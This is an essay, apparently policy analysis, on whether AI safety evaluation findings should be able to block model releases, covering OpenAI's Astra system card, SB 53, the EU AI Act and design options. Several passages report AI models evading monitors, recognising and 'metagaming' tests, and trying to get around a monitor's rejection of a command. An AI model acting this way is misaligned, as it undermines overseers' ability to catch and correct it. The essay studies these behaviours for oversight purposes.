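*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examines reports by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It argues that the companies usually failed to explain why results that looked strong should count as evidence of safety, especially for biological weapons and hacking. This is one critic's reading rather than a systematic count, but METR's later criticism of Anthropic's staff survey is consistent with it.

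OpenAI's card for Astra is better in some places than in others. Readers can follow its reasoning about whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold in biology, even if they disagree with the standards OpenAI chose. OpenAI used four tests and published a warning mark for each. For instance, Astra scored at most 0.45 on a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, against a mark of 0.75. OpenAI says that setting the marks was difficult and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

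It is much harder to follow why OpenAI concluded that Astra falls short of the High threshold for speeding up AI research. A model meets that threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. In one test, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days, and it solved 78%. OpenAI says this is below its warning mark, but in discussing the result it doesn't give the mark or explain how such a score relates to the help a mid-career engineer would provide.

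A test can also make a model look better than it is. In its launch announcement, OpenAI advertised a 100% score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In the card, OpenAI cautions that some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it had memorized. The caveat matters less for the safety decision, since OpenAI had stronger evidence for the Critical rating, but customers who read only the announcement would miss it.

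Medical research offers better evidence on how much a summary can distort findings. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2010) examined 72 clinical trials whose main result was not statistically significant. In 58% of them, the abstract's conclusion made the treatment sound more successful than the result justified. In 2014, Boutron and colleagues randomly gave 300 clinicians cancer-trial abstracts with or without this kind of spin. Those who read the spun versions rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale. The effect was modest, but these were trained readers, and an executive or journalist who reads only a safety overview may be easier to sway.

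### Misleading framing and honest uncertainty

Hedged language can be accurate rather than evasive. AISI didn't know whether Astra would attack real targets, so a firmer statement would have been false. Readers can also mislead people by ignoring such hedges. A headline saying that Astra escapes its monitors, for example, would go well beyond what AISI found.

One sign of honest uncertainty is that the writer can say what would resolve it, as OpenAI did when it mentioned laboratory studies in biology. Another is that the writer scrutinises good and bad results equally. OpenAI's safety overview falls short on the second. It warns readers that the bad monitoring results came mostly from artificial tests. Its third point gives no such warning about the good alignment results, although these also came from tests and simulations, and Astra was more likely than Sol to realise that it was being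 tested.

The system card's copy of that point ends with an extra sentence that directs readers to "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness". On September 9, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of those limitations, adding that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

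## What changes when a safety finding can stop a release?

A company can soften the wording of a recommendation, but softer wording does little to get a model through a test it must pass before anyone may use it. In 2026, safety findings became binding, or nearly so, in three ways. OpenAI began to require alignment tests before its staff could use its newest models widely, laws in California and the EU exposed companies to fines for breaking safety rules, and the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models. As far as is publicly known, only the government's action took a model away from customers. OpenAI does not appear to have said who can lift its restriction, and the American state laws mostly punish companies for breaking their own rules.

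### OpenAI's blocking evaluation

GPT-6 Astra had to pass what OpenAI calls "blocking alignment evaluations" before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. It then went through a period of restricted use before more of the company got access. OpenAI introduced both steps after the attack on Hugging Face.

The chief executive or a delegate is most likely to have the power to lift the block. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves final decisions to leadership, and OpenAI mentions no exception for the new tests in its safety overview. If that rule applies to them, leadership could let staff use a model that had failed, and the finding would still be advisory.

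Even a block that leadership can lift changes what happens by default. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical new model, fails its alignment tests. Under an ordinary advisory system, engineers can start using it unless an executive stops them. With a block, they have to wait until somebody approves an exception, and there will probably be a record of who approved it. The FDA went against its advisers much less often when it could follow their advice by doing nothing, so the default may matter a good deal.

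Outsiders can't tell how hard it is to pass the tests that can block a release. OpenAI has published many alignment results for Astra, but it's unclear which tests could have stopped its release, what score it needed, or whether any version failed.

OpenAI's security rules are easier to check, because an engineer can establish whether a job is cut off from the internet, while deciding that a model is aligned enough takes judgment. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed each job to decide what could safely resume. Some jobs restarted under new controls, while others needed further changes first. OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, so it will evidently accept such a block, at least just after an accident.

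On September 28, the day it confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a similar condition for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

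A rule requiring a safety case before release would be harder to ignore than a recommendation, because a missing document is easy to notice. But a team in a hurry can write a weak safety case, so the rule will have little force unless someone outside the team reads the case and can reject it.

### What do the new laws require?

Some laws require a company to publish safety rules and follow them, while others let an authority forbid or withdraw a product. The American state laws on frontier AI are almost entirely of the first kind, and the EU has both kinds.

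| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | A fine if the company breaks its own rules |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A fine for violations |
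| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The audit follows the calendar, not the launch |
| EU AI Act, with powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

SB 53 doesn't oblige a company to do what an evaluator recommends. If the company's framework forbids only "unacceptable" risks, the company decides what is acceptable, so it can probably overrule an evaluator without breaking the law. The law is easier to enforce if the framework promises an outside test of every new model and the company skips one, because California's attorney general could then point to a specific broken promise.

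Some of OpenAI's promises could be useful in this way. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to recording why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For Larch, the company might write that its reasoning depends on nobody finding a universal jailbreak for biology. If a tester found one a month after the launch, a regulator with that document could ask why the model was still available. OpenAI would find that question much harder to answer than a general complaint that the model was unsafe.

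SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers must let staff report serious dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Employees who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter had asked for something like this. Executives can still overrule an employee who reports a danger, but they can't lawfully keep the report from the board.

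SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it covers. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company exactly at that level takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Executives may worry more that a lawsuit could make internal documents public.

### The first accusation under SB 53

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High for cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent such a model from acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

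OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute was over what OpenAI had meant by its own rule. A company has an advantage here because it wrote the rule and can say what it intended. Before SB 53, OpenAI's reply would have settled the matter in practice. Now a court could reject the company's reading, but only if the attorney general brings a case, because private groups can't sue for the fines.

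No court appears to have fined a developer under SB 53 so far. California sued OpenAI in November, but for public nuisance, a claim that is much older and broader than SB 53 and doesn't depend on a company breaking its framework.

### Why the states can't forbid a release

California and New York both came close to banning dangerous releases. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the state later enacted a milder law, SB 53.

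New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Law firms and the companies that must comply benefit because the states' rules are now fairly alike, but evaluators in New York have lost the clearest legal ground for saying that a company may not release a model.

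Illinois went further than the other states in checking developers' risk assessments. Kalkar and colleagues report that its law requires qualified independent professionals to audit large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk every year. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own testers, and would at least create an outside record of it. But a model released in February might have been replaced by the time the auditor examines it in December.

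California passed another law in September 2026, SB 813, that lets organisations apply for official recognition as independent verifiers of AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues point out that no developer has to hire one. They also argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use the verifier tested, and that an updated model needs another review. This is sensible but would be demanding for companies that update their models every few weeks.

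### What the EU can do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over models already on the market. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale accidents and loss of human control. If the Commission has serious concerns, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

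The Commission can stop a model, but developers don't need its approval before they launch one. This power works poorly for models whose weights people can download. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a leading developer to withdraw a model yet.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they release it, and not to release it if they aren't. The companies set the criteria and make the initial decision themselves, much as they would under SB 53, but the Commission can later disagree and act on its own view.

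The Code also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI says it will update a report if it reasonably believes that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", for instance by a serious incident or by further training that changes the model's abilities. It also says it will consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That could leave regulators with an outdated report on a model that millions of people still use.

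### The models that Anthropic had to withdraw

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

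Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The article's main conclusion is that they amount to a de facto licensing system. If the government can make a company withdraw a model for releasing it without approval, the company may effectively need a licence, or permission, to release one.

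Export controls are an unusual way to stop a release. They normally let the government require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. But leading AI companies have customers and staff from all over the world, so restricting foreigners' access to a model can make it impractical to offer the model to anyone.

The threat of such an order can also pressure companies to agree to voluntary measures. A company can legally refuse to give the government early access or to limit a launch, but it will probably agree if it thinks it could lose several weeks of sales by refusing. We don't know how much this influenced OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6, and the company may have had its own reasons to start with a limited release.

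Under an ordinary licensing system, companies would know what they had to prove, how long a decision would take and how to appeal. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a government evaluator's finding would stop a launch, or whether officials might stop one without a finding.

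Some members of Congress want formal powers instead. Kalkar and colleagues describe the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 under which licensed organisations would assess large developers every six months. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a revised version of that bill and two other proposals would each let the government block dangerous models. None of the three is law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

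### Options between advice and a veto

A company or legislature could give findings more force without letting an evaluator stop a launch indefinitely. The table shows what would happen if an evaluator advised against releasing Larch and the chief executive disagreed.

| Design | What the chief executive would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer to each objection | Reply to every point before the launch | The answers may be superficial |
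| Publication of overruled advice | Let the public see the disagreement | Some details could help attackers |
| Fixed delay | Wait, perhaps for 30 days, and then decide | Nothing may change during the wait |
| Appeal to the board | Persuade the directors if the evaluator appeals | Directors may rely on what management tells them |
| Retest by the objector | Let the evaluator test the repaired model | It takes time and continued access |

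Requiring a written answer is the least demanding of these options and would have helped in several past cases. US transport officials already have to reply to each safety recommendation they receive. If OpenAI had been required to reply in writing to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) about the missing summaries of Astra's reasoning, it would have had to say whether it planned to fix the problem.

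Publishing the advice would put more pressure on an executive. The British government has used a version of this for decades. If the top official in a department thinks spending is improper or poor value for money, the minister can go ahead only by giving a written direction, which the government normally publishes. In June 2015, officials objected to a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a children's charity in financial trouble. Two ministers ordered them to pay it, and the charity closed that August. The objection didn't stop the payment, but it was clear afterwards who had given the warning and who had overruled it. By contrast, the public never learned who approved the launch of the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

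AI companies could publish a short statement that an evaluator had advised against release, leave out the technical details, and let the evaluator confirm that the statement was fair. This might make some evaluators more cautious about objecting, since they would have to defend their advice publicly. But executives could no longer overrule them quietly, and that benefit seems to outweigh the drawback.

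Fixed delays are common in American merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, which gives officials time to investigate and go to court if necessary. The executive order's 30 days of early access resemble this, except that companies don't have to take part. A delay helps when more testing could resolve the problem, but it does little good if the evaluator and the chief executive already agree on the facts and differ only about how much risk is acceptable.

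An appeal to the board would handle that kind of disagreement better. Transluce can do something close to this at OpenAI by taking its findings and disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's own staff would benefit from the same right. If the company can't reverse a release, it should wait for the directors' answer before launching.

I would start by requiring developers to give any tester who finds a serious fault a working copy of the repaired model to retest. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards but couldn't verify the repair, and Apollo never tested the released version of Claude Opus 4. This rule would have covered both cases. If the findings were also published, everyone could see whether an executive had released a model that failed the same test twice.

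### Do binding findings backfire?

Critics of binding findings object that officials can misuse or hide a power to block, and that safety systems sometimes stop harmless activity. There is good evidence for both objections. Critics also argue that people game compulsory tests, and there is evidence of this from other industries. The evidence is weaker for their claims that binding rules cause companies to write vaguer thresholds or make evaluators report less.

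Companies have a reason to write cautious promises once breaking them can lead to a fine. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to "meet the baseline legal requirements" and kept more ambitious practices in the separate Preparedness Framework. It sets out three tiers of danger for loss of control but describes most of them as exploratory and likely to change. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can "reliably" evade detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI found that Astra could "sometimes" evade its monitors. Whether a future model gets stronger safeguards could depend on whether OpenAI judges that it evades detection "reliably" or only "sometimes".

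But OpenAI's rules were vague before they had legal force. About five months before Newsom signed SB 53, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment." The law can't have started the vagueness, though it may have encouraged it. A legislature could also avoid much of this problem by writing some of the thresholds itself.

A more serious objection is that companies may game binding tests. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Because the tests were binding, Volkswagen stood to gain from cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

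When a failed alignment test blocks a release, the team can't use the model until a version passes, so it is under pressure to keep trying. The company can then game the test without intending to. Suppose a dangerous version of Larch has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If engineers make small changes and try five versions, none of them safer, the chance that at least one passes is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Evaluators can reduce this risk by using new tests after each failure and counting the failed attempts as evidence.

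The model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Astra did more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding work. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The company says researchers can treat tests where this happens much like tests whose answers the model has already seen.

Two of OpenAI's results are more encouraging. When researchers counted only coding tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. However, a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also built some tests after Astra's training had finished, so engineers couldn't have trained the model to pass them. In one of these, a second AI system had just rejected one of the model's commands as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried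 to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

New tests keep this advantage only while they are new. If OpenAI used the same ones to decide whether to block the next model, its engineers would know what that model had to pass. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence besides fixed tests: monitoring during training, monitoring during use, and adversarial audits, in which investigators look for bad behaviour. A decision based on all of them would be harder to game than one based on a single score.

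Evaluators might also volunteer fewer warnings if each one could stop a launch. There seems to be no direct evidence of this in AI, but Danish air traffic control shows how strongly people can respond to the consequences of reporting. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to let controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. They filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The comparison isn't exact, because the controllers feared punishment for their own errors, but it supports separating testing from launch decisions.

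Even a test run honestly will sometimes block a safe model. Suppose a company develops 20 models, one of them dangerous, and uses a test that catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. On average, it will correctly block 0.9 models and wrongly block 1.9, so about two-thirds of its blocks will be mistakes. Blocking releases on this basis might still be worthwhile if each mistake delays a release by two weeks and the dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but it would not be if each mistake caused a year's delay.

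Medicine offers some evidence that requiring approval before release can do substantial harm. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 law requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but few doubt that slow approval of a good drug can hurt patients who need it.

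The AI evidence so far concerns individual tasks. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safety checks might stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious link to hacking. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For customers using OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. The same false alarm therefore does much less harm where somebody can correct it quickly, and a company could apply this to releases by promising a fast retest after every block.

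Political interference has looked like the most realistic objection in 2026. The government could make Anthropic withdraw two models without a public standard for when it would do so. Even if officials had excellent safety reasons, an administration could use the same power to punish a company it disliked or favour a competitor. Politics can also weaken safety rules, as it did when the governors of California and New York rejected bans on dangerous releases.

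A law could limit the danger of models being blocked for political reasons by giving the decision to a body that politicians can't easily dismiss. It could also require the body to publish its standards, explain each block to the company and hear appeals within days. A company that suspected a political motive could then challenge the decision before losing customers to competitors.
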